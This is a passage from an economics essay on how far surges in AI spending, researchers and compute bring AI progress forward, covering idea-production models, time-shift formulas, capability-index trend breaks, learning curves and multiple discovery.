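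Part of Epoch AI's argument already looks doubtful. Epoch AI expected investors to see how each expansion paid off before funding a much bigger one, but the five firms' spending forecasts for 2026 were about double what they spent in 2025. The argument about construction time has held up better, since companies can commit money much faster than builders can finish the buildings. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and some of them don't start until its 2031 financial year.

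AI may also be taking resources from other industries. Wachter and Wachter cite an analysis from early 2026 which found that American companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk without AI. AI firms may have been outbidding other companies for electrical equipment and construction workers. But the other companies may have cut back for unrelated reasons, in which case AI firms were using workers and factories that would otherwise have been idle, and their spending took little from other industries.

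### New researchers and researchers who move

One AI company can grow quickly by raising pay because it can recruit from the others, but the field as a whole can't. Suppose ten companies each employ 100 researchers, and one of them raises pay by 20% and attracts 30 people from the other nine. If the others match the offer and win their people back, every company again has 100 researchers but pays them 20% more. The supply elasticity of researchers is therefore much higher for a single company than for the whole field, and the field's elasticity is the one that matters for the pace of AI.

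Large pay offers are also hard to interpret. A very large offer to one famous researcher mainly reflects how much competing companies value that person. It is of little use for estimating the cost of adding a thousand competent engineers, which matters more for the field's total research input. To measure how much research the money adds, one would need to know how many people work in the field, what they did before, and how much average pay has risen for people of the same ability.

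Companies also recruit professors, which can reduce the future supply of researchers. A professor who joins a company can keep doing research, but their students can suffer from losing a supervisor, as students did after the German dismissals.

Suppose 100 AI professors spend half their time on research, and each trains one new researcher every two years. If they all move to companies and do research full-time, the field immediately gains the equivalent of 50 full-time researchers. Once their current students have finished, perhaps five years later, universities produce 50 fewer new researchers a year. Within another year, the gain is cancelled out by a shortage that keeps growing. The loss would be smaller if universities could replace the professors, if the students found other supervisors, or if companies trained people themselves.

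Similarly, if a company outbids a university laboratory for chips, AI development may speed up while the laboratory's research on proteins or the climate slows down. Funding a new chip factory avoids this problem in the long run, but the factory needs builders, engineers and electricity that might have gone to something else.

These losses combine, so additionality can be low even when no single loss is very large. Suppose an AI company spends an extra $100 million, with $60 million going to serving customers and $40 million to research. Higher prices absorb a third of the research money, leaving about $27 million of research at the old prices. If a quarter of the people and chips used for that research come from similar work at other AI companies, the field gains $20 million of research input. Additionality is then 20%, even though the company can accurately report spending $40 million more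 on research.

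## Models of how research effort turns into progress

How much extra research input speeds up a technology depends on how often researchers duplicate one another's work and how quickly improvements get harder to find. Economists usually describe both with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024). The model also implies a simple limit on how many years a surge in research input can save.

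### The equation, term by term

In the model, a technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology. For a chess program, it could be the inverse of the computing time needed to play at a given strength. R is research input, and θ is a constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements in a year. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because some of them run the same experiments or pursue the same ideas. With λ at 0.5, 200 researchers working for one year do only 71% as much useful work as 100 researchers working for two. Erdil and his co-authors cite a study that pooled many earlier estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

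The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the technology's level, so a fixed number of researchers can keep it growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once the technology has doubled, because ideas are harder to find. If β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier, and growth accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that β is well above zero in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

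### Long-run growth

Suppose research input grows at a steady rate g_R. For the technology to grow at a steady rate too, R^λ and A^β have to rise equally fast, so that they cancel out in the equation above. R^λ grows at λ times g_R, and A^β grows at β times g_A, the growth rate of the technology. Therefore

λ × g_R = β × g_A

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R

A field that starts at a different growth rate moves towards this one. If it is growing faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises too quickly for research input to offset, so growth slows. Growth picks up in a field that starts below this rate.

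With r = 0.5 and research input growing by 4% a year, the technology ends up growing by 2% a year. If research input then doubles permanently and keeps growing by 4% a year, the technology's growth rate rises for a while but eventually returns to 2%. By then its level is 2^0.5, or 1.41, times what it would have been. More generally, multiplying research input by k multiplies the long-run level by k^r. In an earlier model by Paul Romer, with β = 0 and λ = 1, doubling research input would double the growth rate permanently.

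The returns to research, r, also determine how much more effort a field needs to maintain the same percentage growth. Each time the technology doubles, research input has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 4 when r is 0.5 but only about 1.4 when r is 2.

### How much sooner milestones arrive

If a field's input rises permanently by a factor of k, the technology's long-run level rises by a factor of k^r. Without the extra input, the technology would have grown at r × g_R and would have reached that higher level later. The delay is

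time shift = ln(k^r) / (r × g_R) = ln(k) / g_R

The returns to research, r, cancel out. When r is low, extra research improves the technology only a little, but that small improvement would also have taken a long time without the extra research.

Permanently doubling research input gives a field the input it would otherwise have had later, so it can bring progress forward by at most the time input would have taken to double anyway. If input grows at a continuous rate (g_R) of 4% a year, that time is ln(2)/0.04, or about 17 years. If input triples every year, g_R is ln(3), or 1.10, and the time is 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

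The full time shift takes a while to build up, because the field gets the higher input immediately but not the research that would have come before it. To see how the lead grows, move everything that involves A to one side:

A^(β−1) dA = θ × R^λ dt

Reaching a milestone from today's level therefore takes a fixed total of R^λ, added up over time. Suppose the field reaches the milestone t years after the increase, and would have reached it s years later without it. The two totals must be equal:

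k^λ × (e^(λ g_R t) − 1) = e^(λ g_R (t+s)) − 1

Solving for s gives the lead:

s = ln[k^λ − (k^λ − 1) × e^(−λ g_R t)] / (λ g_R)

The term containing t shrinks at the rate λ × g_R, and s approaches ln(k)/g_R. Neither A nor β appears in this limit, so it is the same however advanced the technology is and however quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Lead from permanently doubling research input | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
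|---|---|---|
| Input grows 4% a year: after 10 years | 7.1 years | 3.6 years |
| after 20 years | 11.0 years | 6.4 years |
| after 50 years | 15.6 years | 11.6 years |
| eventually | 17.3 years | 17.3 years |
| Input triples every year: after 1 year | 5.6 months | 3.5 months |
| after 2 years | 6.9 months | 5.3 months |
| after 5 years | 7.5 months | 7.2 months |
| eventually | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |

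For slow-growing fields, the eventual lead is a poor estimate of the lead gained over the next decade. With λ = 0.5, after ten years the field has gained only about a fifth of its eventual 17-year lead. A field whose input triples every year gains most of its lead within two years.

The growth rate in the formula is the one the field would have had without the surge. Suppose research input would have grown by 20% a year, but it triples in one year and then goes back to growing by 20%. Input is then 2.5 times what it would have been, and the eventual time shift is ln(2.5)/ln(1.2), or 5 years. Dividing by the growth rate during the surge, ln(3), would wrongly give ten months. The figure of 7.6 months for a doubling therefore applies only to a field whose input would have tripled every year without a surge. If a surge makes input grow faster year after year, k keeps rising and the time shift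 has no upper limit.

The formula also requires k and g_R to measure real research input, but analysts often have data only on spending. If higher prices absorb the same proportion of the surge as of ordinary growth (measured in logarithms), ln(k) and g_R shrink by the same proportion and the time shift doesn't change. But supply usually responds less to a sudden increase in spending than to a gradual one. With the illustrative supply elasticities used earlier, 0.2 over one year and 2 over ten, a sudden doubling of spending would at first raise research input by only 12%. If input stayed 12% above its old path, and spending would otherwise have grown by 4% a year, the eventual time shift would be about 4 years, instead of the 17 calculated from spending alone. The shift would be larger if supply caught up later.

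### When a surge ends

A temporary surge in research input puts a field ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but the lead shrinks if input returns to its old path and keeps growing. Suppose a field's input grows by 4% a year, with λ = 1. If its input doubles for ten years and then drops back, the field is 7.1 years ahead when the surge ends, 5.0 years ahead a decade later, and 1.6 years ahead four decades after the surge. The lead shrinks because the surge added a fixed amount of research, which a growing field needs less and less time to do.

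In a field whose input triples every year, the lead fades much faster. A surge that doubles input for one year leaves the field 5.6 months ahead, but the lead shrinks to 2.2 months after one more year and to less than a month after two.

The technology's advantage in quality can last longer than its advantage in time. When β is above zero, the surge raises A^β by a fixed amount, which matters less as A^β grows, so the percentage advantage in quality also fades. When β is 0, the percentage advantage is permanent, so if the surge made the technology 50% better than it would have been, it stays 50% better. The advantage in time still shrinks if research input keeps growing, because the technology improves by a larger percentage each year and a 50% improvement takes less time.

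| After a temporary surge | Does the percentage advantage last? | Does the lead in years last? |
|---|---|---|
| β above 0, input growing | No | No |
| β = 0, input growing | Yes | No |
| β above 0, input constant | No | Yes |
| β = 0, input constant | Yes | Yes |

Whether a lead in time lasts therefore depends on what happens to research input, not on β. If input was constant before the surge and returns to the same level, a surge that adds ten years' worth of research brings every later milestone forward by ten years.

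### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms, defining it as the growth of each technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They found that research effort was rising substantially almost everywhere, while research productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

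Chip research could have had high returns despite that decline. Suppose chip density doubled every two years for 45 years while research input rose 18-fold. Density would have grown at a continuous rate of about 35% a year and research input at about 6%, which puts r between 5 and 6. Growth per researcher falls whenever the number of researchers rises and the growth rate stays the same, but in this example each doubling of research input still came with a huge increase in chip density.

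For the US economy as a whole, the returns look much lower. Bloom and colleagues measured technology by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Assuming λ is 1, they estimated β at about 3.1, which gives an r of 0.32. Each time productivity doubles, the country would need almost nine times as much research to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

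Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. They found that American firms now produce more patents for a given amount of research, and that the elasticity of patents to research input is flat or rising. Firms' growth, however, has declined after allowing for growth in their patents. This evidence isn't conclusive, because changes in patent law can raise the number of patents without raising the number of ideas. It does suggest that r can be high for inventions and low for economic growth, so an estimate of r for the whole economy may be a poor guide to how quickly engineers can improve a particular technology.

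Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people enter research first, so average ability falls as the profession expands. They attribute a substantial part of the fall in research productivity to this effect. The effect would stop once the profession stopped expanding. If they are right, research input, adjusted for ability, has grown more slowly than the number of researchers, and ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as they seem to be.

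An analyst estimating the effect of a surge can mistakenly count new recruits' lower ability twice, first by reducing the estimate of extra research input and then by multiplying that estimate by an r that is already low for the same reason.

### How economists estimate λ and β

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research input. It gives r but not λ or β separately. With enough data, economists can instead fit a regression, which in simplified form is

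log(growth rate) = constant − β × log(A) + λ × log(R) + error

The regression has to separate the benefit of more research from the harm of ideas getting harder to find, which is difficult when technology and research input rise together. In the US productivity data, their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and his co-authors calculate that, for separating the two effects, 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations.

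Another method, maximum likelihood, uses a version of the model that includes chance and picks the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. For US productivity, this gave an r of about 0.25, close to the figure from Bloom and colleagues. But the method couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the measured research had no effect. These data therefore provide little support for the belief that research raises productivity, though there may be other good reasons to hold it.

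Computer chess offers better data because research input and progress moved together less closely. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test possible improvements on a shared platform. They measured research input as the number of tests a day. They measured the level of technology by converting the program's chess rating into computing time saved, with a gain of about 99 rating points equivalent to doubling the computing time.

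The estimates for Stockfish are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which give an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests would eventually make Stockfish 77% more efficient. The number of tests grew by about 23% a year, so by the time-shift formula, a permanent doubling would bring later versions forward by at most about 3 years. Because λ is low, Stockfish would be only 3.5 months ahead after one year and 1.2 years ahead after five.

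The chess data suggest that research input mattered, with a p-value of 0.004 against the hypothesis that λ is zero. But developers may have run more tests when the program seemed promising, which is the selection problem again. Erdil and his co-authors could not find a good instrument to deal with this.

For other kinds of software, the only data were an average rate of progress over several years and the number of people publishing papers on the subject. The estimates therefore came from Bayesian methods, which start with a very wide range of plausible values and narrow it using the data.

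| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |

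The intervals are wide. In reinforcement learning, doubling research input might eventually raise efficiency by 37% or multiply it by almost 13. Even these intervals are valid only if the model is right and the number of authors is a good measure of research input. Some of the underlying data are also rough. The two-year figure for logic solvers combines a statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

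The uncertainty about r doesn't affect the long-run time shift, because r cancels out. But how quickly the lead builds up depends on λ, which is even less certain. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6.0. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they duplicate each other's work.

### Why dividing growth rates can mislead

For Stockfish, dividing 55% annual growth in efficiency by 23% annual growth in tests gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. This shortcut is accurate when both growth rates are steady, but many fields start out growing faster than they can sustain.

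In a hypothetical field, λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1. Research input grows by 10% a year, and the technology starts out growing by 30% a year. Its growth slows as ideas get harder to find, but still averages about 22% a year over the first decade. Dividing 22 by 10 gives an r of 2.2, more than double the true value. A fixed number of researchers could also keep improving a technology for years, in which case input growth would be zero and the ratio would be infinite.

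The ratio can instead understate r just after a sudden jump in the growth of research input, because progress takes time to speed up in response. Dividing recent AI progress by recent growth in AI research could therefore give too low a figure.

Badly measured inputs can distort the result just as much, whichever method the analyst uses. Suppose a technology improves by 20% a year, while the number of people working directly on it grows by 40% and the number in the wider field grows by 10%. The ratio of improvement to input growth gives an r of 0.5 with the narrow measure and 2 with the broad one. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures often grow much faster in a new field because they start from a smaller base. An analyst who counts only researchers will also credit them with progress that came from faster computers or from discoveries in neighbouring fields.

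For some technologies, economists can't build a usable measure of research effort. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but the decline depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to build a data series that covered all of it.

Measures of progress have similar problems. One estimate puts Chinese productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 at 3.6% a year, while another, which used a different series for national output, puts it near zero. Software efficiency also varies by task, since a new algorithm may save far more computing time on large problems than on small ones.

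### Breakthroughs, new directions and feedback

The basic model describes smooth progress, but Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and his co-authors allowed for random jumps when making their estimates, but jumps that large were still rare in their simulations.

When a milestone depends on a single breakthrough, the time shift is only an average. Suppose the breakthrough has the same small chance of happening every month, and a surge doubles that chance. If luck were independent with and without the surge, the breakthrough would still come later with the surge about a third of the time.

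The model also treats all research as interchangeable, but years spent on the wrong approach may contribute very little, as in Japan's Fifth Generation project. A surge can bring milestones forward more than the formula suggests if it funds neglected approaches, or less if it draws everyone into the same approach.

A technology can also speed up its own research, as AI does when it helps to write code. If it only makes each researcher more productive, this feedback has the same effect as a lower β, and the time-shift formula still holds. But if AI can replace researchers, or if better AI attracts more investment, an early gain leads to more research input later, so the initial increase grows and the lead can grow too.

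## How much would have come anyway

The time-shift formula needs an estimate of how fast a field would have grown without the surge. Researchers can extend the trend from before the surge, separate the effect of accumulated production from the effect of time, or check how soon somebody else made the same discovery. Extending the trend assumes that budgets would have kept growing at their old pace. The time until a second discovery shows how much later the discovery would have come without the first team but with all its rivals still working.

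### Extending the old trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and goes back far enough to show a trend from before most of the AI surge. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fits two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record, testing 5,000 possible dates for the change in pace where the lines meet. The best fit puts the change on 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, almost 90% faster.

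If the old pace would otherwise have continued, then

time shift = years since the change × (new pace ÷ old pace − 1)

By the end of 2025, the time shift comes to 1.73 × 0.85 years, or about 18 months. But the 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times the old pace, so the shift could be between six months and more than three and a half years, even with the date of the change held fixed. The date is also uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't test a smooth exponential curve, which would have no break.

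Another analysis by Epoch AI, with data to September 2026, separates reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, from non-reasoning models. Reasoning models have raised the record by 14 points a year since September 2024, while non-reasoning models had raised it by 6 points a year. By June 2026 the record was 162, which the non-reasoning trend would not reach until 2029, so the time shift is nearly three years. Extending the earlier analysis to the same month gives a shift of less than two years. The pace before reasoning models looks slower in the later analysis partly because it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and so leaves out the large improvement that GPT-4 itself brought.

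### Why money can't take all the credit

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. It also lists several changes that arrived within a few months of one another: developers used more compute to run their models, relied more on reinforcement learning after the initial training, and taught models to write out their reasoning. Spending rose sharply in the same year, so a trend line can't separate its effect from the effects of these changes.

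The timing suggests that new data centres didn't start the acceleration. The five big technology firms spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022, and a new data centre takes a year or two to build. The latest plausible start date for the acceleration is August 2024, and even that was too early for most of the equipment bought in 2024 to have made much difference. But AI's share of the firms' spending may already have been growing, and AI developers could rent more chips without waiting for new buildings.

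Some of the acceleration may have come from using the same compute differently. *METR time horizons*, a forum post, argues that progress will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Suppose its share rises from 1% to 50% while total compute doubles. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 100-fold, but it would have grown 50-fold without any extra money, just from the change in share, which a developer can make only once.

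The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem and can't use outside tools. Developers had not been training them to work this way. The other measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. This suggests that the new methods mattered, since a general effect of money should have appeared in WeirdML too. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

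The effects of money and methods may also have depended on each other. Suppose the index would gain 8 points a year with neither, 9 with the money alone, 11 with the methods alone and 15 with both. The money then adds 4 points a year if the methods exist but only 1 if they don't, so no single share of the speed-up can be attributed to it.

Nor does the old trend show what would have happened on a fixed budget, because AI budgets were already growing before 2024.

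Part of the acceleration may also come from how the index is scaled, because a one-point rise doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. *General capability*, another forum post, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100.

A further speed-up may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which develops Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

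Epoch AI's index shows a straight line over the same period. One reason may be that METR counted unreleased models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The indexes also differ. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if METR is right, the progress might not have come without the money, which helped pay for the AI systems that now assist with the research.

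### Experience or the passage of time

Economists face a similar problem with manufactured goods, which tend to get cheaper as output grows. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. This is Wright's law:

cost = constant × (cumulative output)^(−b)

With b at 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Economists also apply the name Moore's law, beyond computer chips, to any cost that falls at a steady rate over time:

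cost = constant × e^(−at)

A surge in production makes a product cheaper sooner under Wright's law, but not under this version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls over time at the same rate however much is produced.

Both may be partly true, but steady growth makes their effects impossible to separate. If output has long grown at a rate g, cumulative output also grows at g, and the cost falls at a rate of a + b × g. We can measure that total, but not a and b separately. Suppose output grows by 20% a year and the cost falls by 10% a year, both at continuous rates. All the explanations in this table fit that history equally well, but they imply different costs after a surge in output.

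| Explanation | a | b | Annual fall in cost if output growth doubles to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Half time, half experience | 5% | 0.25 | 15% |
| Experience alone | 0% | 0.5 | 20% |

Cause and effect can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose the cost falls by 5% a year regardless of output. Demand grows by 5% a year for other reasons, and by another 5% because of the lower price. Output then grows by 10% a year, and an economist who compares cost with output will estimate b at 0.5, even though experience has no effect on cost. William Nordhaus made this criticism of Wright's law in 2014.

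Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to avoid both problems. The armed forces bought what the fighting required, mostly regardless of price. In March 1942 the official criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and did not include price. Output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so it did not simply grow with time. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours needed per car kept falling.

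For each product, the economists compared changes from month to month:

change in log cost = −a − b × change in log cumulative output + error

They did this for 152 series of labour hours, mostly for aircraft, and for price indices covering branches of the War Department. For another 523 products, they had only one early and one late cost, so they compared the change between those two dates.

| Data | Average fall per month | Share due to time | Share due to experience |
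|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 54% | 46% |

In the labour data, labour hours fell by 6.6% a month while cumulative output grew by 20.1% a month. Since b was about 0.22, experience explains 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall and time explains the other 2.2. If cumulative output had grown half as fast, labour hours would have fallen by 4.4% a month, and a year's improvement would have taken 18 months. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

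That conclusion is an average over very different products, and some of the evidence for it is weak. The contract-price estimates rest on only seven series, and the effect of experience disappears when each series is allowed its own time trend. The economists also had to estimate how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war. Other assumptions often gave time a larger share, though Lafond and colleagues say only implausible ones would raise it above about 70%. Cumulative output and time were still fairly closely correlated during the war, at 0.59 to 0.86, so the war only reduced the problem of separating their effects.

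The share due to time also differs from what would have happened without the war, because it covers any improvement unrelated to a product's own output, including knowledge from other industries and perhaps from the wartime research contracts. For example, a tank factory may have benefited from methods that aircraft makers developed for the war, and the calculation would attribute that benefit to time. The share due to experience has a similar problem, because it includes the effects of research and new machinery that grew along with production.

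Analysts shouldn't apply the equal split to AI, because the wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in larger numbers, while AI developers keep replacing theirs. AI spending has also grown too steadily since 2024 to separate its effect from that of time. A sharp fall in spending would reveal more than several more years of growth, because analysts could see whether progress slowed too.

### Discoveries made twice

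If two people make the same discovery independently, it would probably have been made even if one of them had never worked on it. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They argued that an invention depends on existing knowledge and tools as well as on talent, so once these are available, several people may arrive at the same invention.

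Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. Many discoveries appear to have had only one discoverer because others gave up when they learned that somebody had beaten them. Merton still thought talent mattered. Other scientists also made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries, but it took about 30 people to do so, which suggests that Kelvin would have been much harder to replace than any one of his results.

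Lists like these leave out ideas that nobody else had, so they can't show how common those ideas are. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's 264 cases with what would happen if 1,000 blindfolded people each reached for one of 1,000 apples at random.

| People who made the same discovery | Merton's cases | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
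| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is close except in the last row, perhaps because some ideas were much easier to find than others. In the apple model, 368 apples attract one person each and another 368 attract nobody. If discoveries worked the same way, 58% of the discoveries made would have had only one discoverer. So there can be a long list of multiple discoveries even if most discoveries had no second discoverer. But the model leaves out Merton's point about people who stop when somebody beats them, so it probably makes discoverers look harder to replace than they were.

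The time between the first and second teams' discoveries measures how much later the discovery would have come without the first team, provided the second team worked independently and would have kept to the same schedule. If the second team learned from the first team's results, this gap understates the delay.

Protein research offers cleaner evidence because structural biologists deposit their results in a shared database that keeps them confidential for a time. In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein identified races in which the losing team deposited its structure before the winner's became public, so it could not have copied the winner's entry. The losers were only about 2.5% less likely to publish and received about 20% fewer citations. At least in this field, a team that is nearly finished usually publishes even after losing the race, so the second discovery remains visible.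 Teams that gave up earlier don't appear in the data.

Rivals also affect one another's schedules. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted more competition, and that scientists finished projects on them faster but did lower-quality work. Without the first team, the second might have taken longer and been more careful. The gap between their finishing dates would then understate how much the first team's absence would have delayed the result, although some of the time saved came at the expense of quality.

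A larger difficulty arises when the same surge also funded the rivals. Suppose 20 teams are looking for a new method, and each has the same small chance of finding it every month, so that any one of them working alone would take five years on average. On average, the first team finds it after three months and the second about three months later. The winner therefore brought the method forward by only about three months. But if the surge paid for 18 of the 20 teams, the other two alone would have taken 30 months on average. The surge therefore brought the method forward by 27 months, more than eight times the gap between the first and second teams.

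## Models of AI progress with less money, compute or staff

AI research has lost funding during slumps known as AI winters, and two researchers have looked for the effect in long-run data. Others have modelled what would happen if AI companies had fewer chips or people, and their models imply slower progress. How much slower depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and the evidence on that is poor.

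### AI winters in the long-run data

The first AI winter lasted from 1974 to 1980, and the second from 1987 to 1993 or, by some accounts, 2000. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared several decades of AI output with the computing power and people available to produce it. In their model,

output in a year = constant × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

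The exponents are elasticities, which Douglas and Verstyuk took from data on American research organisations rather than fitting them to AI data. These organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay, and under textbook assumptions about competition, an input's share of income equals its elasticity. That gives elasticities of about 0.8 for researchers and 0.2 for computing power. Halving computing power would then cut a year's output by 13%, while halving the number of researchers would cut it by 43%.

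The model fits fairly well. Computing power has doubled about every two years, which in the model would by itself double output every ten years. AI papers and patents have grown at about that rate, with no obvious exception during the two AI winters.

The data could hide even a severe slump, so that is only weak evidence that the funding cuts did little harm. Before 2000 there is only one observation per decade, and the whole first winter could fall between two of them. The computing figures cover the entire US economy, and Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI always received the same share, so a cut in AI's share wouldn't appear. That assumption seems to have failed recently, as the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

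For most of the period, output is measured by papers and patents, which researchers can keep producing even when AI systems have stopped getting better. Scientists who lost AI grants may also have published similar work without calling it AI. Chess ratings go back further than most benchmarks, but early chess programs didn't learn from data.

An elasticity of 0.2 is probably also too low for today's AI companies, which buy far more equipment than ordinary research organisations. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training large models. If compute accounts for the rest, its elasticity would be 0.67 by the same reasoning, and halving compute would cut output by 37%.

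### If compute grew half as fast

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute a much larger role. They model METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The model starts with training:

task length = F(A × C)

C is the compute used to train a system and A is algorithmic efficiency, so algorithms that are twice as good are worth as much as twice the training compute. Algorithms improve according to the standard equation for research, with the compute used for experiments, E, as the only input. In the long run, A therefore grows r times as fast as E. If a 1% rise in A × C makes tasks γ% longer, then

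growth in task length = γ × (growth in C + r × growth in E)

Companies may keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate, which gives

growth in task length = γ × (1 + r) × growth in compute

As long as γ and r stay constant, halving the exponential growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. This is a milder change than halving compute, since a company whose compute would have tripled in a year would still increase it by 73%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for r from another study of OpenAI. These values imply that 1% more compute eventually increases task length by about 0.9%.

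Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family differ in size but share algorithms, so differences in task length should come from compute. The researchers tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' task lengths from benchmark scores. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The fit held over roughly a ten-thousandfold range of compute, but the largest models did slightly worse than predicted. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

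This test covers only the link between training compute and task length, not the model's assumption that more experiments lead to better algorithms. Past growth can't show whether that assumption is true either, because compute and task length both rose steadily from 2019 to 2025. Economists have the same difficulty separating the effects of experience and time on manufacturing costs.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

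Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for pre-training, the main stage of training a language model. He estimated how much compute the inventors of each had used. About half would have been possible with only eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more compute than GPT-2's training used in 2019. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

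His count gives equal weight to minor and major improvements. It also leaves out failed experiments, later tests on larger models, and whatever companies have kept secret. For improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount inventors use has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a compute shortage would rule out more improvements in future.

An improvement that takes few resources to invent may still need a lot of compute to be useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that the most important advances tend to depend on compute.

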